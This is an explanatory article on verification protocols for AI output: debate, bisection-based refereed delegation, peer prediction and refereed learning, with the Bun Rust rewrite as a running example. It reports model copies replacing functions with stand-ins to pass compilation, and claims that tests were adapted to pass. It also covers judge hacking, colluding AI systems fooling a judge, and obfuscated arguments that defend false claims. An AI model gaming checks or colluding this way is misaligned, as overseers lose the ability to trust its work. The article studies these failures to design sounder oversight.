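# Verification by challenge and competition: protocols that do not depend on one trusted verifier

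## Why verification is divided between opposed parties

Verification by challenge and competition covers methods for checking claims that the checker could not verify alone. One party defends the claim, another attacks it, and a third, usually weaker or busier than either, decides the small part still in dispute. In a related group of methods, several evaluators assess the same things, and their reports are compared according to a rule. Computer scientists first studied these methods as abstract questions about computation. People now use them to settle disputes over outsourced computing work, and AI researchers propose them for supervising systems whose output is too long or too difficult for people to review.

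Code review is a convenient example. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it. Some pull requests are now far too large to read. In May 2026 the makers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, merged one that rewrote Bun in another programming language and added more than a million lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of a language model, running about 64 at a time, produced the rewrite in eleven days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so he is an interested party. Suppose a single reviewer, human or model, must decide whether such a change is correct but can read only a small part of it.

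### One reviewer with a blind spot

If the reviewer's errors were random, repeating the review would remove most of them. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time on independent readings will be right about 94% of the time by taking the majority verdict of five. But if the reviewer never checks which version of a library (ready-made code that the program calls) runs on the production machines, all five readings will miss a wrong version. The unanimous verdict will then look more certain than a single reading but be no more reliable.

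By a standard formula, n votes with correlation ρ carry as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language models predicted the results of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. Votes from one model had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.51, so 16 of them counted as about 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Adding more votes would never raise that total above about three. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes, so accuracy alone does not explain their agreement.

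Taking more votes from a model judge does not guarantee that it will pick the right side of a comparison. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) covers 23 pairs of AI systems in which human voters clearly preferred one system. One model judge, Haiku 4.5, failed to reproduce the human preference reliably on a single pair at any sample size in the study; another, GPT-6 Luna, failed on 16. Model judges can err in either direction when they review code. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), they changed their verdicts on the same code in response to cues in the prompt, such as who had written it. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), more elaborate instructions can make a model find fault with correct code.

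A reviewer's blind spot does limited damage when faults occur by chance. A reviewer who misses one faulty change in twenty lets few through. But that rate applies only to accidental faults, and once authors benefit from approval, they have a reason to produce faults the reviewer will miss. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an author or training procedure that repeats whatever was approved last time will drift towards the blind spot whenever exploiting it is easier than being right.

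A compiler was the checker in a similar case, the Bun rewrite. A compiler translates code into runnable form and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it accepts a function that does nothing useful. Copies of the model had been told to get every part of the program to compile, and they replaced troublesome functions with stand-ins. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions.

When the checker is a judge, this is usually called judge hacking. The model learns to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed it in a model trained on the verdicts of a single model judge, even though they averaged eight verdicts on every attempt. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another's reward.) In a companion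 post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless the training includes something to prevent it. Their evidence comes from mathematics problems and does not establish such a general claim. If they are right, replacing the judge with a better one would delay judge hacking but not prevent it.

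### The same change as a dispute

The alternative is to give the reviewer an ally with an interest in finding the fault. The prover makes the claim, here that the change is correct, and defends it. The challenger attacks the claim. The judge gives the final ruling. (Many authors call the judge a verifier or referee, and the challenger a critic or opponent.)

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes such a dispute over a pull request. The challenger claims that one function gives a wrong value on one input. The prover works through the function on that input and maintains that the value is right. The challenger then picks one line of this working, a call to a library, and denies that the library behaves as the prover supposes. The prover cites the documentation. The challenger answers that the production machines run a different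 version from the one documented. The argument can stop there because the version number is easy to look up. The judge checks it and rules without having read the rest of the change.

That ruling concerns one version number but decides the outcome for the whole bundle, which needs justification. If the change is correct, a prover who answers well can reduce every objection to a fact that supports the prover. If the change is faulty, at least one objection leads to a fact that counts against the prover, and the challenger has to choose that objection. The prover's win on a single point is therefore evidence about the other million lines only to the extent that the challenger was looking for the worst fault and could have found it. If a careless challenger attacks a harmless line, the judge's ruling will be correct but give almost no evidence about the change.

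The procedure also has to hold the parties to what they have said. A prover who could revise the working after the challenger had picked a line would never be caught in an error. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems by debate, therefore counts switching arguments as admitting defeat.

The Bun project used part of this arrangement. For each piece of work, one copy of the model wrote the code, and at least two others, working in separate sessions, only looked for reasons it would fail. No judge ruled between them. Another copy applied the corrections, and the main check on the result was a test suite with over a million assertions. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, lists an extremely robust test suite among the conditions for repeating the feat. Sumner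 reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, but Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* cites critics who said the developers had adapted some tests so that the new version would pass. Both statements can be true, since a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. If the critics are right, the weakness lay outside the reviews, because a prover that can change the tests can pass them without answering the reviewers' objections.

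### Three designs

Two parties who disagree about the result of a computation can use bisection to narrow their dispute to one step. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the procedure. Each party commits to a hash of the machine's final state, which is a short fingerprint of its whole memory. If the hashes match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the judge guides the parties through a binary search, first asking whether they agree on the state at the midpoint. The fault is in the second half if they agree and in the first half if they don't, and the judge repeats the process on that half. About thirty rounds reduce a billion steps to one. The judge then carries out that step and compares the result with what the parties claimed.

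Here, a judge that can execute a single instruction correctly replaces the authoritative verifier. *Dave* (2024) points out that the instruction must also be cheap to execute if the judge is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

Most claims do not come as a list of machine steps. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other in ordinary language, each choosing what to argue, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that a passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would have chosen Alaska because of a passport problem that the express service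 solves.

Debate can therefore address questions that bisection cannot, but its end point is less definite. A judge's opinion on the last contested statement replaces the verifier, and the result also depends on the premise that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this premise as an empirical question to settle separately for each setting.

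Evaluators can also check each other without arguing. Several reviewers separately grade the same set of changes, and a formula scores each reviewer by how their grades relate to the others'. This is called peer prediction when nobody knows the true answers. A statistical pattern in the grades can then take the place of a judge, but only if the reviewers do not all make the same mistakes. That is a real concern, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten different model judges amounted to about 3.5 independent ones.

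### What a guarantee promises

Theorists want a protocol in which someone defends a claim to be both complete and sound. It is complete if a party defending a true claim can win, and sound if a false claim loses when its opponent plays well. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A judge who rejects every pull request achieves soundness, and one who accepts every pull request achieves completeness.

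Many of the proofs rely on the one-honest-party assumption, that at least one participant follows the protocol truthfully and is able to do so. The judge need not know which participant this is. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, give the assumption a precise form. Their judge has to choose the more accurate of two prediction models, h₀ and h₁, with the help of two provers. Let L be a model's average error and h the model that the judge ends up choosing. The protocol must satisfy

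Pr[ L(h) ≤ α · min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η ] ≥ 1 − β

whichever of the two provers is honest, and for every possible behaviour of the other. The numbers α and η set how much worse than the better model the choice may be, and β is the permitted chance of failure. "Every possible behaviour" carries most of the weight. The dishonest prover may lie, answer at random or act against its own interest, and the bound still holds.

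Other guarantees rely on rewards instead of assuming honesty. At best, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. More often, theorists can show only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. Suppose a company pays code reviewers a bonus whenever their verdicts agree. Honest review may then be an equilibrium, but it is not dominant, because a reviewer whose colleagues approve everything does best to join them. Approving everything is therefore also an equilibrium. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game, not just one, leads the prover to answer almost all questions correctly.

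A guarantee that rests on reward holds only if the parties competently pursue that reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that even in theory, a debate gives an accurate signal only when both AI systems try as hard as they can to win. A challenger who does not care about winning, or who wants something else more, breaks the guarantee even without lying. Under the one-honest-party assumption, by contrast, one participant's indifference does no harm as long as the other is honest and able.

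Canetti and colleagues suspect that the gap is often small in practice. Two selfish provers have reason to behave as honest ones would if the rewards for exposing the other's inconsistencies and the penalties for being at fault are large enough. They point to a commercial system that uses a related protocol between competing parties, which is encouraging evidence but not a proof.

### Four questions for any scheme

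We can therefore ask the same four questions about any of these designs: who must be honest, how capable the challenger must be, what the judge must still get right, and what happens if the parties collude.

Who must be honest depends on whether the pull request is correct. An honest and able challenger is enough to stop a faulty change, and an honest and able prover is enough to get a correct one accepted, provided the judge rules correctly in both cases. A scheme that compares reviewers with each other usually needs more than one honest reviewer, because a single honest reviewer among many who share an error appears to be wrong.

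It is harder to ensure that the challenger is able to refute false claims. Irving and colleagues want debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger prover may lie in ways that the challenger cannot refute, and they suggest running the same network on both sides. Equal strength may still not be enough, because a prover can submit code with a fault that neither side can locate, even if both know it exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol for this situation. Bisection simply requires that the challenger be able to run the disputed computation.

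The judge can easily look up a version number, but must also see that the wrong version makes the function fail, and that this failure is a reason to reject the change. Human judges bring their own beliefs, and Irving and colleagues worry about a debate that depends on a premise which both debaters accept and the judge does not. Critics, like provers, can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained did so by writing at length, until the researchers limited their words.

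Disputes and debates depend on opposition between the parties, which collusion removes. In *Outsourcing Computation* (2019), a buyer has two agents run the same program and pays both if their answers match. The agents could agree on an invented answer and collect the fee without doing the work. The paper's remedy is a large reward for an agent who breaks the agreement and tells the truth, which gives each agent a reason to distrust the other.

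Zero-sum rewards serve a similar purpose in debate. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but saw that without a prior definition of honesty, the two could tell lies that fit together. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that AI systems whose aims had already diverged from their developers' could easily collude to fool a judge, so they rely on starting training before that happens. Faults can also go undetected without collusion. The writers and reviewers of Bun's new code were copies of one model, so a fault that every copy overlooks gets through review.

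## Proofs about a weak judge and competing provers

Theorists usually begin studying these disputes by giving both parties as much computing power as they need and limiting only the judge. They then ask which questions the judge can settle by listening to the parties, and how much work that takes.

### What a debate can decide

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. It may take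 very long, since a machine with only 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 different states before it repeats one. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, but nobody has proved that it is larger even than P.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, which reads the question q and the debate and outputs one bit. Without debaters, H can decide only problems in P. If a prover can supply a statement x for H to check, H can decide problems in NP. If a challenger can then reply with a statement y, the answer is "yes" when the prover has an x that H accepts whatever y the challenger gives. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

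| Statements in the debate | The answer is "yes" if | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P |
| one | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, a class above NP |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The theorem concerns the last row. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because it uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula. Irving and colleagues only have to read each ∃ as a move by one debater and each ∀ as a move by the other.

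Lecture slides from the University of Washington sketch a proof of the textbook result. Suppose the claim is that a machine with limited memory gets from its starting state to an accepting state. The ∃-player names the state halfway through the run, and the ∀-player chooses which half to challenge. They repeat this bisection until two states remain that should be one step apart, which is easy to check. The run may be exponentially long, but because each round halves it, polynomially many rounds suffice. Each state fits into a short message because the memory is small.

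Debates of this kind cannot decide problems outside PSPACE. A machine could compute the result of optimal play by exploring every possible debate in turn, storing only the current one.

### One path through a million

A small game shows how the judge saves work. Alice and Bob take turns, with Alice moving first. Each turn offers ten moves and the game ends after six turns, so there are 10^6 possible games. Alice claims that she can force a win. The judge knows the rules and can tell who won a finished game, but doesn't know how to play well.

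To check Alice's claim by brute force, the judge would have to look at up to a million finished games. A written strategy from Alice would cut this to 1,000, one for each combination of Bob's ten options at his three turns. In a debate, Alice and Bob play once and the judge looks at one result. If Alice's claim is true, she can win whatever Bob does, by always choosing a move that keeps it true. If it is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps it false. With 60 moves instead of six, the written strategy would lead to 10^30 finished games, but the debate would still produce only one.

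The same method works for counting. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below some very large number, which would take far too long to do one by one. In a small version, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says that four primes lie below 8 and three lie from 8 to 15. The judge checks that four and three make seven. Bob knows that the second half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to name 14 or 15 as a prime. The judge can find the lie by testing the one number she picks.

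The judge only added small numbers and tested one of them. A false total cannot have two true parts, so in every round Alice had to give a false number for at least one half, and Bob only had to challenge a false half. If she had claimed the true total, six, at the start, no challenge by Bob could have beaten her.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge does not in itself prevent strong debaters from giving correct answers, but it does not show how to train such debaters or that a person can replace H.

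### Public and private messages

Chandra and colleagues studied the alternation of "there is" and "for every" in 1981, long before AI debate. Their alternating machines are theoretical computers with two kinds of branching step. At one kind, the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at the other, only if all of them do. Alternating machines that run in polynomial time decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that debate can decide.

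In a debate, both parties hear everything. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced a model in which the judge exchanges private messages with each prover. One prover argues for "yes", the other for "no", and whichever is right follows the protocol. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, summarise what Feige and Kilian established about this model in 1997. With a single round of questions and answers, the judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can decide exactly those in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. (Another paper had shown that such games cannot go beyond EXP.)

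Privacy therefore helps the judge a great deal. One private round achieves as much as a public debate of polynomial length, although neither prover can respond to the other. With more rounds, the judge can handle computations that use exponential memory as well as exponential time, where a single state would be too long to send. Mathematicians have also proved that EXP contains problems outside P, but they have not proved this for PSPACE. Much less is known about games of intermediate length. *Class Description*, an entry in a catalogue of complexity classes, reports that it is an open question whether even games with a constant number of rounds above one still reach only PSPACE.

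AI debate does not use this extra power. Irving and colleagues consider the opposite arrangement, in which each debater can read the other's activations (the internal numbers its network computes). They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

### One computation and several servers

Protocols that need exponentially powerful provers are of little use to someone renting computers. More realistically, a client with a weak machine pays others to run a long program. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) introduces refereed delegation, in which the client gives the same program to several servers and is guaranteed the correct answer if at least one is honest. The client acts as judge, and the servers need little more power than it takes to run the program.

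Suppose two servers run a program of 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, from the same starting state and send a client different hashes of the final state. The client finds the source of the disagreement by bisection, comparing the servers' hashes after 2^39 steps and then at the middle of each disputed half. After 40 rounds, one step is left. The servers' hashes match before that step and differ after it, so the client runs the step itself and rejects the server whose hash does not match the result.

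The hashes commit the servers to their answers, so neither can change an earlier state as the dispute narrows. With 32-byte hashes, the 40 rounds take about 2.5 kilobytes in total. The servers build each hash as a tree so that the client can carry out the last step without downloading the whole memory. They divide the memory into small blocks, hash each block, then hash the hashes in pairs until one remains. To prove what a block contains, a server sends the block and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, which means about 30 hashes for a billion blocks. The client can then compute the hash of the new state from the few blocks that the step changed.

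An honest server cannot lose this dispute. All its hashes are correct, so any state the servers agree on is also correct, and the client's own calculation of the last step will match what the honest server sent. The honest server can recompute the midpoints as the client asks for them, which takes 2^39 steps, then 2^38, and so on, for a total of less than one more run of the program.

With more than two servers, the client can keep the winner of each dispute and set it against the next server that disagrees. One honest server among ten will defeat the other nine, even if all nine give the same wrong answer, which a majority vote would have accepted. If no server is honest, the procedure still produces a winner, but its answer may be wrong and the client cannot tell.

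*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal article on this work, describes Quin, a prototype that handles ordinary Windows programs. The article reports tests on commercial cloud servers and concludes that Quin is practical for both the servers and the client.

Server B has run the program, so it can identify which half to challenge. Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, explains why the client cannot replace server B by challenging a random half each time. A cheating server needs a false claim in only one half, and if the client chooses the other, which happens with even odds, the server can make only true claims from then on. The client has to guess correctly in every round, so for a computation of T steps the chance of catching the server is 1/T, or here less than one in a trillion.

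A theorem from the early 1990s, which Rothblum cites, shows that a judge can also check any claim in PSPACE by asking a single prover random algebraic questions. However, the honest prover's work in that method grows faster than any power of T. Rothblum's own protocol keeps that work polynomial in T and the client's work small, but it relies on a cryptographic assumption. Competition therefore does not let the client check claims that it could not check with one prover. It does keep the protocol simple and the servers' work low, because each server runs the program and answers questions about it.

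### Fewer rounds and longer messages

Forty rounds may be too many if each message takes a long time to arrive, but the client can reduce the number by asking for more hashes at once. If each server sends 1,023 hashes per round, the hashes divide the computation into 1,024 parts, and four rounds are enough because 1,024^4 = 2^40. Each server then sends 4,092 hashes in total instead of 40.

Kol and Raz establish a similar trade for circuits, networks of simple logical operations. The size s of a circuit is the number of operations, and its depth d is the length of the longest chain in which each operation waits for the one before. For any number of rounds r, they give a protocol in which the parties exchange about

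d^(1/r) · polylog(s)

bits, where polylog(s) stands for a fixed power of the logarithm of s. For a circuit of depth one million, the first factor is a million with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three. The best earlier protocol of this type with a single prover needed a number of rounds, as well as a number of bits, that grew in proportion to d.

Kol and Raz's protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than bisection with hashes. A hash commits a server to a state only if the server cannot find two different states with the same hash. Cryptographers assume that finding such a pair is infeasible for real computers, but a prover with unlimited computing power could find one and switch between the two states undetected. Kol and Raz use polynomials instead of hashes. The judge needs the value of one polynomial, which encodes the input, at one random point. Their bound on the chance of error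 then holds whatever the dishonest prover does and however powerful it is, provided that the provers cannot communicate.

### Choosing the better of two models

Refereed delegation checks that a server ran a given program correctly. A buyer cannot use it to find out which of two prediction models is more accurate, because that depends on how well their predictions match the world. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues have two competing provers help a judge choose between the models. The judge can ask each model for predictions without knowing how it works, and can find out the true answer only at great expense. One of their examples is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, a laboratory may have to make and purify the proteins and then image them under an electron microscope.

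Suppose the judge will accept a model whose error rate is at most 0.001 above that of the better model. Ignoring constant factors, a judge working alone would need a million measurements. An earlier protocol with one untrusted prover reduces this to about a thousand, which must stay hidden from the prover. With two provers, one of them honest, the judge needs only one measurement. It draws a random sample of cases and asks both provers for the predictions and true answers. If the provers disagree anywhere, the judge checks one disputed value and accepts all the other values from the prover who was right about it. The provers still have to measure the whole sample. Canetti and colleagues can reduce the provers' measurements to about a hundred if the judge also tolerates an error rate 10% above the better model's.

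A margin of 0.001 is useless for comparing two models whose error rates are both below 0.001. Canetti and colleagues therefore also prove a stricter guarantee, in which the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any ε above zero. Only the cases on which the models disagree matter, and these may be too rare for random sampling to find. The provers have to find them, and the judge has to make sure the cases they present are a fair sample.

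The judge does this with the method for counting primes. One prover states the total probability of the cases where the models disagree, then says how much of it falls in each half of all possible cases. The other prover challenges one half, and they keep splitting the challenged half until one case is left for the judge to check. The provers then swap roles. To draw a random case, the judge puts all the cases in a fixed order and picks a random number between 0 and 1. The provers name the case at which the running total of probability, as a share of the whole, passes that number. The judge verifies the running total in the same way.

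When two models disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is wrong. If one model's error rate is more than 1 + ε times the other's, the better model is wrong in less than 1/(2 + ε) of these disagreements. With ε = 0.1, that is less than 47.6%, so the judge can recognise the better model from a sample of several thousand such cases. The required sample size grows as 1/ε² but does not depend on how rare the disagreements are. When errors differ in size, as in predicting a temperature, the guarantee is weaker, with a factor of 3 + ε instead of 1 + ε.

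The judge's work stays small, but the provers may have to examine every possible case, and there are 2^d cases if each consists of d bits. Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol with the stricter guarantee can avoid this, because two models might differ on only one or two hidden cases. Letting the provers read the models' code does not help in general, because a fast protocol would then also solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas that most computer scientists believe takes exponential time. The provers can be fast for some kinds of models, such as those that depend on only a few known bits of their input.

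Another lower bound applies to a judge who receives only random cases with their true answers. Suppose the models disagree on a single case, which comes up once in a million draws. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the wrong model were right. The judge cannot tell the two situations apart until that case comes up, so it needs about a million random cases. To do better, the judge must be able to choose which case to look up and must know how probable each case is. In the protein example, the laboratory can choose which proteins to test and can define the distribution itself, but a judge who has only records of past cases can do neither.

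### Where the assumptions give way

Bisection assumes that two honest servers running the same program get exactly the same result. This often fails for neural networks, because computers round decimal numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In standard arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two honest servers may send different hashes, and the client would then wrongly reject one of them.

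*Verde* (2025) applies refereed delegation to machine learning using RepOps, a library that makes every operation give the same result on different hardware. *TAO* (2025) argues that such methods slow computation and take engineering effort, and it accepts small differences instead. The parties narrow their dispute to one operation, such as the multiplication of two tables of numbers, and the judge checks whether the result lies within a tolerance for that operation. The tolerances come partly from the rules of computer arithmetic and partly from errors measured in practice. This weakens the guarantee because a dishonest server may choose its errors within the tolerance at every step. *TAO* reports that its design withstood the attacks tried, but this does not prove that it would withstand others.

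Irving and colleagues describe the same weakness in debates about random processes. Suppose Alice claims that 40 coin tosses in a row came up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob has no single step to challenge, even though the probability of the whole series is less than one in a trillion. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the process repeatable, but they doubt that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they leave the problem open.

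The last step also requires a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge always misjudges one of 1,000 kinds of instruction and the program uses that kind, a dishonest server can place its false step there and win every time.

The last step is much harder to specify for a human judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Because she has called it the first, she cannot later reject the earlier results on which the lemma depends. The debate can then narrow to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check without understanding every term in it. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only appears logical. They argue that once the judge is skilled enough, only the debaters' abilities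 limit what debate can achieve. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reach that level.

The PSPACE theorem also depends on an honest party who can always find the right move. The Ethereum Blog's *smart contracts courts not smart judges* (2016) describes a simple program that decides whether White can force a win from a given chess position by questioning two outside players who disagree. The program needs only the rules of chess, but according to the post, the honest player must be able to play perfectly. If the honest party instead finds the right move 99% of the time and the opponent exploits every mistake, the honest party wins about 97% of debates that require three moves from it, but only 74% of those that require 30.

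In refereed delegation, an able party is a server that can run the program, so this assumption is easier to meet and honesty is the greater concern. *Verde* warns that servers may collude or suffer related faults, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre. If both servers return the same wrong hash, no dispute arises and the client accepts the error.

Most questions that people would want AI systems to debate are closer to chess than to running a program. An obfuscated argument contains a fault that neither side can feasibly locate. Such arguments do not threaten the PSPACE theorem, because it assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power and can search every part until it finds the fault. A real debater has limited computing power and may not find it.

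## Proofs for debaters with limited computing power

Obfuscated arguments first caused serious trouble in debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems, such as one involving an iceberg and another involving a ball on a string. One person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The researchers chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but probably not solve the problem themselves.

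The dishonest debaters also used simpler tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and choose a convenient meaning later. The researchers countered it with cross-examination, an idea that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), credit to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. When an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy does not know which answer would now be convenient. The organisers cannot copy a human debater, so in the physics debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

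No rule stopped the dishonest side from building long arguments with a fault that nobody could find. Barnes and Christiano describe a method in which the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim holds and that the answer follows from it. After many repetitions, the debater either has a true claim to defend or has collected enough false ones to prove almost anything. As far as the researchers could tell, this worked for every physics question they studied.

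Honest arguments looked much the same. Two that were less than half written out already had about 30 parts each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single part to favour the honest side. However, the evidence is incomplete because, according to a reply under the post, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults.

### A fault that neither side can find

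For example, suppose Alice falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. If a number from 2 to 92 divides 8,633, she is wrong, and if none does, she is right. She therefore splits her claim into two parts, that no number from 2 to 46 divides 8,633 and that no number from 47 to 92 does. Bob tries the divisions, finds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, and challenges the second part. Alice keeps splitting the challenged part, and Bob keeps challenging the half that contains 89, until the only claim left is that 89 does not divide 8,633. The judge checks this with one division and rules against Alice.

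Suppose Alice makes the same claim about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that Barnes and Christiano use as their example. It is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and neither he nor Alice can feasibly find them. So he knows that one of the two halves of her claim is false, but not which one. Reaching a single candidate takes about 1,024 splits. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of ending at the factor is one in 2^1024. If he ends at any other candidate, the judge finds that it does not divide the number and rules for Alice.

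The trick also works in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is hard to settle and as likely to be true as false. She then asserts A and "A implies F" as the two parts of her argument. Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can split any part X further by picking a new statement B of the same kind and asserting "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X". Splitting a true part gives two true parts, and splitting a false part gives one true part and one false part. Twenty rounds of splitting therefore produce 1,048,576 parts, of which exactly one is false. To find it, Bob has to settle 20 of the statements Alice picked.

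Bob can object that one of the parts must be false even though he cannot say which. But a dishonest challenger can make the same objection to a long argument that is entirely correct. If the judge dismisses the objection, false claims win and the protocol is not sound, but if the judge accepts it, true claims lose and the protocol is not complete. Checking parts at random would rarely expose the dishonest argument, because almost all of its parts are correct.

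Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that his failure to find one proves little. But in physics, a debater may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have gone wrong before, a reason that is hard to demonstrate to someone without that experience.

### What is left of the guarantee

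The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob can always tell which half of a false claim is false. Barnes and Christiano never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that AI systems could use compact representations of a problem to find their way through an enormous argument. They later decided this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters work in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems for which one prover can write out a proof that a judge can check in polynomial time using random numbers. A challenger can still save the judge work, but does not extend the range of questions the judge can settle.

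That range leaves out much of what experts know. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write down, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of the expert's confidence comes from having seen many similar cases.

Barnes and Christiano make an exception for arguments whose errors a random search would find. Such an argument may be short or robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. Suppose the judge checks 100 random steps of a million-step argument. If a single wrong step ruins the conclusion, the judge has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. If the conclusion survives unless at least 5% of the steps are wrong, the judge has a better than 99% chance of finding a wrong step whenever the conclusion fails.

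### Writing the whole argument out

The first protocol to meet the objection, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), accepts that debaters have limited computing power. It assumes that an answer can be justified by a sequence of T steps, each of which a person could check. Some steps are mechanical, and others are yes-or-no questions of human judgement. The debaters predict how people would answer these questions, and may lie about their predictions. The judge can ask real people, but should do so as rarely as possible.

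"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater have little work to do. The honest debater has to win with only slightly more effort than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the version without randomness, the debate has three moves:

1. The prover writes out all T steps.
2. The challenger points to one step and to the earlier entries on which that step depends.
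3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step. If it is correct, the prover wins, and otherwise the challenger does.

No challenge can succeed if every step of the prover's computation is correct. If the answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the entries before it, because correct steps would have led to the right answer. The challenger can find the wrong step by running the same computation once.

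Alice's trick with RSA-2048 fails here because she must expand every part of her argument. A person cannot check the step "No number in this range divides it", so Alice would have to write out the divisions, and there are far too many. She loses because she cannot finish her argument, even though Bob still doesn't know where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A model has to search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse the data. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgement. If the search finds 2,000 studies, a person checking the review by hand has to make thousands of such judgements. In the debate, the prover records every decision with the passages that support it, the challenger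 picks one decision, and a person rules on that one.

The prover may also devise its own plan. It then has to justify each part of the plan before carrying it out, and the challenger can attack either the justification or the execution.

Competition between provers matters more when a computation relies on human judgement than it does in disputes over computer programs. The algebraic method of checking a single prover needs an exact definition of every step, and nobody can write a formula for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results showing that the main theorems about single provers are false in general when a computation can consult a source whose inner workings are unknown. Two competing provers avoid this problem because the judge only has to consult the source about the disputed step.

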